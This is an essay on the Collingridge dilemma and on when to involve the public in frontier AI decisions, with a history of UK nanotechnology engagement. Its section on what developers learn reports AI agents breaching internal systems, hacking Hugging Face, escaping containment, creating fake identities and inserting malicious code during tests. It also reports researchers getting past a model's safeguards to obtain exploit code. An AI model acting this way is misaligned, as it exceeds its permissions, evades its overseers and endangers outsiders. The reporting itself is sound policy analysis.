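# When to involve the public in decisions about frontier AI: the Collingridge dilemma and its answers

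## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and what did Collingridge propose?

The Collingridge dilemma is that while people can still change a technology cheaply, they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on technology policy have cited it ever since, mostly with regulation in mind. The same difficulty faces anyone who wants ordinary citizens to have a say over artificial intelligence and has to decide when to ask them.

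Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, so its developers cannot list in advance every use that customers will find for it. The set of frontier models changes quickly because developers replace their models within months. The time between one model and its replacement is called the release cycle.

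Public engagement is any organised process that brings the views of people who are neither experts nor officials into decisions. Governments often use the word "engagement" more loosely. *Steering AI's Future*, a paper for the OECD (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), sorts engagement on AI into informative (blogs and social media), consultative (public consultations) and collaborative. Its two examples of collaborative engagement are bodies made up of governments and experts, which give members of the public little opportunity to take part.

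Deliberation is discussion in which people learn about a question, hear reasons from several sides and reach a considered judgement. An opinion poll, by contrast, records what people think when asked. The best-known setting for deliberation is a citizens' assembly, whose organisers draw members by lot so that the group mirrors the population. The members deliberate and make recommendations, usually over several weekends.

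### The information problem and the power problem

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. Usually one of these conditions fails. Nobody can foresee the effects before the technology is in wide use (the information problem), and by then it is hard to change (the power problem).

Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could have told them what to change, because air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources and the effects on social life all lay in the future. Now that these effects are well known, the car is very hard to change.

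Collingridge called what happened in between entrenchment. As a technology spreads, investment, habits and jobs build up around it and other technologies come to depend on it, until changing it means changing many other things too. Entrenchment also has a political side. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that compares the dilemma with later experience of regulation, describes the late obstacle as the groups that have gathered around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

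Ignorance in 1908 was almost total, and no amount of funding could have removed it. Collingridge calls late control "costly and slow", so it might be made less costly and faster. His remedy aims to do that.

### Decisions that stay correctable

Most people who cite the dilemma leave out Collingridge's remedy. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a movement to build social concerns into research, and found that researchers often cite Collingridge but seldom engage with his arguments.

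Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to solve the dilemma with better forecasts. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that knowledge grows when people find their errors and never through final proof, and he took the same view of decisions. In Bayesian decision theory, a planner lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and chooses the option with the best average result. Collingridge held that planners cannot do this with a new technology because they decide under ignorance, and that a method designed for known risks will mislead them.

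If mistakes are certain but their form is unknown, it is sensible to prepare to correct them. Collingridge called a decision corrigible, or correctable, when a mistake would do little damage and people could discover and fix it quickly and cheaply.

Collingridge held that decisions have to be monitored, by which he meant continuously scrutinising their actual consequences to find errors. This differs from checking whether a project has met its own targets. He favoured technologies in which a wrong choice leaves the outcome little worse than the right one would have. Where nobody knows what a remedy will cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since there is less money to lose. Response time also matters, because a system that takes ten years to replace will go on doing damage for ten years after everyone has agreed that it was a mistake. Alternatives have to remain available, because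 a correction needs something to switch to. Many small units are easier to change than a few very large ones.

Genus and Stirling list the signs Collingridge used to recognise an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Such projects may bring economies of scale while all goes well, but the same features make a wrong decision slow and expensive to undo.

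Collingridge's account of electricity planning shows how alternatives disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Planners assume generous growth in demand, to be safe, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true. Because the planners consider only the consequences of a shortage, another large station always looks safer than efficiency measures or small local generators. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

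Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility is generally expensive. He expected people to go ahead and make mistakes, but wanted the mistakes to be small enough to learn from. His proposal therefore differs from the strict form of the precautionary principle, under which a developer must prove a technology safe before anyone may use it.

### A worked example

An invented example shows the possible benefit of the expense. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of needing a change, which would cost 1 unit now or 10 units later. There are five possible early changes, only one of which is right, and each is equally likely to be that one. The developer can guess now, wait, or spend 0.5 units at the start on a design that keeps the cost of a later change at 3 units.

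| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Guess now | 1 + (0.2 × 0.8 × 10) = 2.6 |
| Wait | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| Pay for flexibility, then wait | 0.5 + (0.2 × 3) = 1.1 |

The guesser always pays 1. When the technology turns out to need a change, the guess is wrong four times in five, and the guesser then pays another 10. So acting early on poor information is worse than doing nothing, and paying for correctability is better than either.

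The result depends on the numbers. Guessing does badly because of the one-in-five odds. A developer who knew which change would be right, and was unsure only whether the technology would need it, could act now for exactly 1, slightly less than the flexible design costs. With the odds as given, guessing beats waiting only if the late change costs more than 25. The flexible design wins because its price is low compared with what it saves. It reduces the cost of a late change by 7, and a change is needed one time in five, so it is worth any price up to 1.4. At a price of 0.5, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing a change is above one in fourteen.

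The table also assumes that a late correction puts everything right. Suppose the error does further harm that no correction can undo. That harm falls on both the developer who waited and the one who paid for flexibility, and only a lucky early guess avoids it. If the irreversible harm is above 37.5 units, guessing has the lowest average cost of the three, though it is still a bad policy because four guesses in five are wrong. Collingridge's remedy works for errors that people can survive and reverse, but it offers much less for other errors.

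Croy objects to the remedy on different grounds. Correctability costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it, but early on nobody can estimate its cost. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because neither the foresight nor the means of monitoring existed. Collingridge gave a partial answer in his next book, *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he argued that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. In the example, that might supply the 10, the 3 and the 0.5, but not the 20%, and Croy is right that nobody can justify the spending without some idea of how likely and how serious the errors will be.

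The idea can be rough, though. Someone who chooses flexibility only has to believe that the chance of trouble is greater than one in fourteen, while someone who guesses has to know which trouble to expect. Flexibility therefore demands much less foresight, so a good part of Collingridge's case still stands. Croy concludes only that some of the alternatives under development should always be correctable. He adds that when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be just as reasonable.

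### How later writers read the dilemma

In its strongest form, the dilemma would make it impossible to control technology, but the historical record contradicts this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* returns to the example of the car. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, partly because a new technology can carry familiar risks. Scientists already know the chemistry of exhaust gases, even if the engine is new, so the information problem is mild in such cases. The article concedes that cleaning up afterwards counts as success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

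Collingridge saw nuclear power as the technology that showed his dilemma most strongly, but the article counts it among the successes of risk management because of its safety record, which owes much to redundant safety systems and a small number of competently run plants. That record doesn't fully rebut Collingridge, because he also objected to nuclear power's lead times, unit size and capital costs, and a reactor can run safely for decades and still be an investment that its owners cannot get out of. The issues that the article describes as still hard to manage include those that involve diffuse and weakly defined capabilities and those in which the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, and both descriptions fit general-purpose AI fairly well.

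Other critics question the assumptions behind the dilemma. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. Collingridge is vague about when "early" stops and "late" begins. In his statement of the dilemma, the relevant knowledge is factual knowledge of consequences. He also assumes that whoever controls a technology stands outside it, like an engineer at a machine tool, and that the technology moves in a straight line from the laboratory to the market.

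Liebert and Schmidt answer that research no longer works this way. In what they call technoscience, practical purposes drive even basic research, so people can examine those purposes at the outset, while the consequences are still unknown. Researchers are also among the participants who shape the result, and no single controller directs them all. Liebert and Schmidt do not claim that this removes the dilemma. They also think Collingridge's criteria, if taken seriously, could stop the development of new technologies altogether, which seems a fair worry about a rule that favours whatever is small and reversible.

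The point about purposes is the valuable one for public engagement, because people who cannot predict what a technology will do may still have clear views on what they want it for and who should benefit.

Genus and Stirling are more interested in power, and they show that Collingridge was too. Besides entrenchment, he named other obstacles to correction. Competing firms or countries settle on one picture of the future, race towards it and stop looking at alternatives. Experts become dogmatic, particularly when the large organisations that commission their work have a stake in the answer. One of his examples was environmental lead in the 1930s, where the findings of a single leading authority, Kehoe, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

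Collingridge proposed drawing criticism from more groups. By 1992 he was writing that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. On this reading, how easily a technology can be corrected depends partly on who has power. Even a design that is technically easy to change will stay as it is if the people harmed by an error have no way to force a change. However, giving every group a veto could also slow corrections down.

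Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, how to bring those people into the decision, or how they are supposed to prevail against stronger parties. They think that later work, including their own field's, still struggles with these questions. They also admit that small, reversible steps are a poor fit for problems such as climate change, which seem to call for large and rapid ones.

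David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed a programme for preparing for surprises, called anticipatory governance. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), he describes it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. It has three components: foresight, engagement with the public and others, and integration, which means bringing social scientists into research while it is under way. In *Anticipatory Governance* (2011), Guston describes how his own centre for the study of nanotechnology did this. Its staff researched social implications, trained scholars, held dialogues with citizens, policy makers, business leaders and scientists, and worked with laboratories to make researchers more reflective about their work.

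Anticipation in this sense means being ready for what might happen and having a plan, whereas prediction means believing that something will happen. Nerlich (2014) borrows this distinction from market traders in *Anticipation and prediction*. It brings Guston close to Collingridge, though their emphasis differs. Collingridge looked mainly for flexibility in the technology and the decision, while Guston looks for it in the people and institutions that will have to respond.

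The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that even this is possible. He argues that we cannot see the future world from the present, and that scenarios tend to be the present projected forward. Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, respond that promoters of technology already make confident claims about the future to win money and allegiance, and that others need to put forward alternatives. That is a good reason to circulate rival visions, but it does not establish the theory's claim that people who discuss them will be readier when a surprise comes.

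Writers on AI policy have since adopted the label. Perset and colleagues apply an OECD version with five elements, including stakeholder engagement. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the EU's AI Act as a response to the dilemma.

### Why the timing of public engagement inherits the dilemma

Public engagement informs decisions about technology, so it faces both of Collingridge's problems. People consulted early have never used the technology, know nobody it has harmed and have to react to someone else's description of it. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* addresses this criticism, that the public was almost wholly unfamiliar with nanotechnology. If organisers wait until people have experience and firm opinions, decision makers have already signed contracts and built data centres.

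Deliberation eases the information problem because participants learn, but it can't teach them what experts don't know. Nor does it make an assembly's recommendations easier to act on, however good its reasoning. Upstream engagement, which means consulting the public before major research decisions or any public controversy, reduces the power problem but makes the information problem worse.

How much timing matters depends on why decision-makers involve the public. Stilgoe and Guston repeat a standard list of three reasons: participation may be good in itself, it may build trust and smooth the way for a decision, or it may improve the decision. An exercise in building trust can take place after everything important is settled, and many critics suspect that it usually does. Improving the decision requires Collingridge's two starting conditions: participants need some information to work from,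 and the decision must still be open.

His remedy also applies to public consultation. A public judgement about a new technology is a decision under ignorance, and people may revise it once they have lived with the technology. If a single consultation has to settle the matter for good, its organisers must pick the perfect moment, and the dilemma implies that there may not be one. An early, poorly informed answer does limited damage if the organisers are prepared to ask again and officials or companies can still change whatever they based on it. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted debate about technology to be continuous and to include technologies that are already entrenched. Asking repeatedly also helps to monitor a technology, since the people who live with it will notice failures that its makers miss. But a second answer is useful only if somebody can still act on it, which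 is much easier for some parts of frontier AI than for others.

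## Which parts of frontier AI can still be changed easily?

Liebert and Schmidt complained that Collingridge never defined where "early" ends and "late" begins. Frontier AI has no single dividing point because its parts become difficult to change at different speeds. A developer can release a successor to its newest model within weeks, while the contracts for the computers run for years.

| Part | How long it lasts | Who can change it | What a change costs |
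|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | Weeks or months as the newest of its line, often a year or more in service | The developer, or a government by order | Delay, lost sales, customers' time |
| Training methods | At least one training run, sometimes many | The developer | Weeks of paused or repeated training |
| Company safety frameworks and model constitutions | Roughly one to three years between major versions | The company alone | Little money, some reputation |
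| Laws | Years or decades | Legislatures and courts | Years of negotiation |
| Data centres and spending commitments | Years | The company, with its suppliers and investors | Billions of dollars |
| User habits and connected software | Longer than any one model | Users and business customers | Relearning and rewriting |
| Published model weights | Indefinitely | Nobody, once people have copied them | No recall at any price |

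### A single model

Developers publish the dates on which they release and withdraw models, mainly for businesses whose software uses them. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and deprecations page, and Google's log of changes to its Gemini models. The table covers Anthropic's Opus line and OpenAI's main general-purpose models, leaving out cheaper and specialised versions. It also includes three Gemini models that Google withdrew quickly.

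| Model | Released | Days until its successor | Retirement | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 75 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 111 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 73 | Not before 24 Nov 2026 | At least 365 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 70 | Not before 5 Feb 2027 | At least 365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 42 | Not before 16 Apr 2027 | At least 365 |
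| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 57 | Not before 28 May 2027 | At least 365 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 60 | Not before 24 July 2027 | At least 365 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 98 | 11 Dec 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 28 | 1 Apr 2027 | 504 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 84 | None announced | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 50 | None announced | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 76 | None announced | – |
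| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 56 | None announced | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 93 | 9 Mar 2026 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 63 | 8 Oct 2026 | 142 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 20 | 8 Oct 2026 | 56 |

On average, Anthropic released a new Opus model every 70 days and OpenAI released a new flagship every 65. Most models stay in service much longer than that. GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's newest model for four weeks, but customers will have had about sixteen and a half months to use it. Anthropic had released five newer Opus models by the time it retired Opus 4.1. Several generations are therefore in use at once, so a decision about "the current model" covers only some of the models people use.

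Google changes its cheaper models more quickly. It replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, although it had advertised an introductory price that would last until the end of the year. It now automatically sends requests for the old model to the new one.

Access to a model can also be changed after its release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government banned foreign nationals from using it or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm, according to the company statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

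Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards to get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

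Changing Fable 5 late took less than three weeks, largely because it ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It is less clear whether the change was needed. Anthropic says that weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, though government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

### Training methods and the pause over GPT-6 Astra

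OpenAI changed part of its training process in the summer of 2026. During tests, its AI agents had breached internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends. It paused some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. In these runs, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused.

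GPT-6 Astra was one of the models affected. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that models must pass before staff may use them. It released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

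This correction came late in development, after OpenAI had built the model but before any customer depended on it. It also seems to have caused fairly little disruption, mainly two weeks without some frontier training and a longer wait for the larger runs. Even with the delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, sooner than its average gap of 65 days.

Such a decision still depends on the company's willingness to fall behind. Days before OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

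The pause also left the general training method unchanged. Developers train one very large model on huge amounts of data, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at particular tasks. They have bought chips, hired staff and written software to suit this approach, so replacing it would take far longer than two weeks.

### Company rules and laws

A company safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. A model constitution describes the values and behaviour a developer tries to train into its models. Anthropic published one for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026.

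These documents outlast several models, but a company can rewrite its own framework whenever its leaders agree. A new constitution takes longer to have an effect, since the developer has to train models on it. Rules get harder to change when other parties rely on them. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Once they all use it, none of them can easily change it alone.

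Laws vary in how easily they can be changed. The export controls on Fable 5 took effect at once and lasted 18 days. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before his successor revoked it. Statutes take longer to make and to undo. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. At the recent pace, OpenAI or Anthropic would release about seventeen flagship models in that time.

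A statute can last for decades. Eguiluz and colleagues give the example of the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which the US Congress passed in 1962 after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, and which still underlie the testing of medicines. Legislators can build in some flexibility. Under the AI Act, for example, developers can test systems under official supervision in "regulatory sandboxes", and the authorities can suspend a test if serious risks appear. Numbers written into a law, such as thresholds for computing power, may go out of date sooner than the rest of the law.

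### Data centres and spending commitments

Data centres are large, expensive and specialised, traits that Collingridge took as signs of an inflexible technology. Computing capacity is limited enough that Anthropic retires older models to make room for new ones, so developers have good reason to commit to future capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Once a company has promised to pay for years of computing, a public decision that slowed its sales would threaten its ability to pay.

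A developer can rent computers on short contracts, which makes it easier to change its plans later. Suppliers usually charge more for short contracts, as Collingridge would have expected.

These commitments fix the scale of AI more than its design. A data centre can run a cautiously designed model as well as a recklessly designed one. Its owners could rent out the machines or use them for another kind of AI, but they would find it very hard to accept much lower demand for computing.

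### User habits and connected software

People get attached to particular models. According to LPCentre, OpenAI withdrew older models around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, then restored access because of the confusion this caused. Anthropic has published guidance for users who have come to value the character of a model it is about to retire.

Businesses have more practical reasons to resist a change. According to Anthropic's notes, code written for Claude Sonnet 5 can break in five ways on its successor. The post *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, on Google's developer forum, came from a developer whose live systems relied on two models due to be shut down in June 2026. The replacements on offer were still previews, which Google can withdraw at short notice; it had given eleven days' warning before shutting down Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

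Existing users had, in effect, made the two older models harder to remove, and both stayed available after the June date. In September 2026 Google restricted them to people who had already used them and promised to keep serving those users until further notice. It said it wanted to keep enough capacity for existing work as well as new applications.

AI companies formally recognise that customers depend on particular models by giving notice before retiring them. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster.

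### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Most leading companies do not publish the weights of their best models. When a developer does publish them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, for example by removing its safeguards.

When OpenAI delayed an open model in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as a reason that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," in a statement quoted by Samaa TV. A developer can publish a better version later but cannot make people delete the old one, so the last chance to correct an open model is just before publication.

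Retiring a closed model is reversible. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again one day.

Published weights also limit what controlling other models can achieve. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit in the Fable 5 case, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes weights. A permanent ban on Fable 5 would not have affected the copies of Kimi.

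In the previous section's worked example, an early guess was worth making only when an error could cause large, irreversible harm. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model could be such an error. But holding the weights back while testing the model is better than guessing, because the developer can still publish them later and cannot undo publication.

### What developers learn before and after release

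Being able to change frontier AI helps little if people do not know what to change, and frontier models have surprised even their developers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that test results forced AI companies to rethink some of their safety assumptions in the summer of 2026. Researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had built their own message board, and Anthropic and Meta each reported that models had escaped the closed environments meant to contain them.

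Testing before release supplies some of the missing knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Developers can look for such behaviour while a model is still easy to withdraw, although in these cases the tests created risks for outsiders. Preparation still misses some problems. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers still found a way round them. Developers must also wait until after release to see what employers, teachers or criminals will do with a model.

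### Does rapid replacement help?

An optimist would say that fast release cycles weaken Collingridge's dilemma. Developers replace their models anyway, so they can add a correction for little extra money, much as the flexible design in the worked example kept later changes cheap. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is considerably harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier. Anthropic put a hidden watermark in Fable 5.1's text from the model's launch in September 2026, and by November had extended it to older models such as Opus 4.7.

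Eguiluz and colleagues argue instead that AI makes the dilemma worse, because organisations keep deploying it in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise harm only after a lot of it has happened.

Replacing models quickly also makes it harder to monitor their effects, and Collingridge thought this monitoring essential. By the time a six-month study of users is published, the model will be two or three releases old, and its developer can reply that the new model is different. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models they need for ongoing and comparative studies, though it lets them apply for access to some.

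Customers remain dependent on AI even as individual models are replaced. When OpenAI retires a general-purpose model, it recommends replacing it with another of its own. Customers keep their accounts, their connected software and the jobs they have reorganised around AI. Each switch takes effort, but a company that has dismissed its translators will find it much easier to move to the next model than to do without one.

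*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes US government tests of nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms. Almost all of them made far more errors for some groups than for others, and false matches were a hundred times more common for images of West African men than for Eastern European men. A supplier can replace a faulty algorithm with a software update. But American police forces had already bought such systems without any regulation, and they could search databases holding the faces of half the country's adults. Better software would reduce the false matches but leave that surveillance in place, and might strengthen the argument for using it.

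The optimist is right that a developer can fix faults in a model's behaviour, provided it wants to and has not published the weights. But a new release does not remove harms that come from what people have built around AI, so Eguiluz and colleagues are right about those. If the new model is cheaper and more capable, it also gives people more reason to keep building.

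## What was upstream engagement, and what did the nanotechnology experiments do?

In the mid-2000s Britain tried to consult the public about nanotechnology before many people depended on it. Nanotechnology means making and using materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Materials can behave differently at that scale. For example, gold is normally unreactive, but very small particles of it make a highly effective catalyst, as Macnaghten, Kearnes and Wynne explain in *Nanotechnology, governance and public deliberation*.

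The name "upstream engagement" comes from comparing technology to a river that runs from the laboratory down to the shops. Supporters of the approach wanted the public to have a say early, near the research stage.

### Why Britain moved to early engagement

*Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) traces Britain's interest in early engagement to controversies over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) and genetically modified (GM) food. In 1990, while cattle were dying of BSE, the British government told people that eating British beef carried no risk. In 1996 ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected meat. The episode damaged trust in the way government used scientific advice. Shipments of GM soya set off the second controversy the same year, and this time people objected to the technology as well.

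Until then, scientists had mostly blamed public mistrust on ignorance. A 1985 Royal Society report said scientists had a professional duty to promote public understanding of science. Critics called this view the deficit model because it assumed that people lacked knowledge and would be reassured once they had it. BSE made the view hard to defend, since the people reassuring the public had been wrong. In 2000 the official inquiry into BSE called for openness about uncertainty, and a House of Lords committee said that direct dialogue with the public should become a normal part of making science policy.

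Dialogue could still come too late. Macnaghten (2009) recounts in *Engaging Nanotechnologies* that Britain had little public discussion of agricultural biotechnology in the 1970s and 1980s. By the late 1990s, when protest made a debate unavoidable, governments and companies had already committed themselves, which was Collingridge's power problem. The government did not hold its national debate on GM crops, GM Nation?, until 2003.

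GM regulators had also asked a narrow question. From 1990 an expert committee assessed each GM crop separately for risks to health and the environment. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006), in *Governing at the Nanoscale*, argue that the committee became the place where people fought over the politics of GM crops, because Britain had no other official body that judged them. But the committee had no means of dealing with what GM farming as a whole might do to the countryside or the food system.

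In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) turned these complaints into a programme. They wrote that British scientists had first tried to educate the public and then, after 2000, to talk with it. Talking was an improvement, but organisers usually confined the discussion to risks, and it had no clear connection to decisions about research. Wilsdon and Willis wanted people to ask why scientists were developing this technology and not another, who needed it, who controlled it, who would benefit and whether those people could be trusted. They also wanted people to ask early enough for the answers to affect what scientists did.

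Engaging the public early did not by itself prevent the controversy over GM crops in Britain, as an example from Wilsdon and Willis shows. In 1994, two years before the trouble over GM soya, the Science Museum and a government research council held a three-day conference on plant biotechnology. A panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts in front of more than 300 people and drew up its conclusions. Nobody had arranged for policy makers to use them, and one commentator described the conference as an admirable initiative in "a political cul-de-sac".

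### The academies' report of 2004

Nanotechnology looked like a chance to do better. In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a halt to the use of manufactured nanoparticles in research and new products. Ministers and scientists feared that nanotechnology would become "the next GM". In summer 2003 the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the national academies for science and engineering, to study its possible effects on health, the environment and society.

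The academies appointed a working group of 15. Besides scientists and engineers, it included an ethicist, an environmentalist, a consumer advocate and a social scientist, Nick Pidgeon, which was unusual for either body. The group took evidence for a year and reported in July 2004, in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*. Its 21 recommendations included treating manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and not releasing them into the environment, until more was known about them. The group also recommended that young researchers study the ethical and social side of their work, and that a properly funded public debate begin early enough to inform the main decisions.

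The group had already consulted the public through a representative survey and two workshops, with different results. The survey found that few people knew what nanotechnology was, and that those who could define it mostly liked it. In the workshops, people heard about possible uses and questioned a scientist. They were enthusiastic about the benefits but worried about long-term risks and about control. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, give more weight to the workshops because the participants had discussed the subject with one another. They also warn that when few people have heard of a technology, the choice of method can affect the results. Collingridge's information problem therefore also affects the measurement of public opinion.

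Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon offer a working definition of upstream engagement. Affected parties discuss and deliberate about a technology that might prove controversial, at an early stage of research and development, before it has significant applications and before any public row. They take from the academies' report three senses in which nanotechnology was still upstream in 2004:

- Investment: governments and companies had yet to make many of the decisions about research funding and facilities that would steer the field.
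- Impacts: the more radical effects were still hypothetical, or depended on combining nanotechnology with other technologies.
- Awareness: nanotechnology had little place in the British media, so most people had no settled opinion of it.

The claim about investment needs some qualification. Macnaghten, Kearnes and Wynne cite an estimate that worldwide research funding reached $8.6 billion in 2004, and note that chip makers had used nanoscale techniques for 20 years. British governments had supported the research since the mid-1980s, and manufacturers were already adding nanoparticles to skin creams and cleaning products. It was too late to ask whether to spend heavily on the field, but the public could still influence which uses received money.

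Between August 2004 and January 2005, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people with an interest in the academies' inquiry. Six came from science and industry, five from campaign and consumer groups, nine from social research and science communication, two from the academies' staff and two from government. Pidgeon had taken part in the inquiry himself, so the good reviews it received call for some caution. Several interviewees had expected the academies to bury the issue, but some of them changed their minds when they learned who was in the working group.

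Interviewees of all kinds liked the proposal for public dialogue but disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted the public to influence the research. Others saw a chance for scientists to present their account before newspapers and science fiction shaped public opinion. These aims conflict when the public objects, because those seeking guidance will find the objections useful, while scientists hoping to win people over will see them as a failure. One campaigner saw no sign that anybody in charge intended to change anything as a result of dialogue.

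### Three reasons for engaging the public

Daniel Fiorino's 1990 classification helps to explain the disagreement. It labels the three reasons for engagement on Stilgoe and Guston's list: normative (engagement is right in itself), substantive (it improves decisions) and instrumental (it wins trust). Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon apply the classification to nanotechnology, as do Wilsdon and Willis.

The substantive reason makes the strongest case for starting early. In 1996 the US National Research Council advised risk assessors to involve affected people from the moment they framed the problem. Any concern the experts miss at that stage will be missing from all the later analysis, however careful it is.

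Each reason also implies a different test of success. An exercise can give people a fair hearing without changing the decision, and it can raise trust without doing either. Wilsdon and Willis thought engagement on nanotechnology had to be substantive and shape decisions as well as inform them.

The government's own statements leaned towards building public trust. Its ten-year science strategy of 2004 promised upstream debate, and described the alternative as public scepticism holding back technologies that were ready to use. In its reply to the academies, the government agreed to pay for dialogue, which it called crucial in "securing a future for nanotechnologies". Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon noticed that the reply did not use the word "upstream". An official programme followed in August 2005. Its six aims included helping citizens and scientists to explore their hopes and concerns together,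 and maintaining public confidence by showing that public concerns had affected regulation. None of them included the possibility that the public might change which research received money.

### The experiments

The programme was mostly a list of projects that others had already planned, each with its own funders and aims. The table also includes three later exercises, two of them abroad.

| Exercise | Date | Who paid | Members of the public | Time |
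|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK | June–July 2005 | Two nanotechnology research bodies, Greenpeace and a Newcastle University centre | 16 | 25 hours on nanotechnology, 20 on another topic |
| Lancaster–Demos focus groups | Summer–November 2005 | Economic and Social Research Council | Five groups, then 12 people with 12 scientists | About 4 hours a group, then one day |
| Nanodialogue 1: contaminated land | January 2006 | Sciencewise (a government scheme) and the Environment Agency | 13 | Three workshops |
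| Nanodialogue 2: research councils | May–June 2006 | Sciencewise and two research councils | A small group, four at the last session | Three workshops and a visit |
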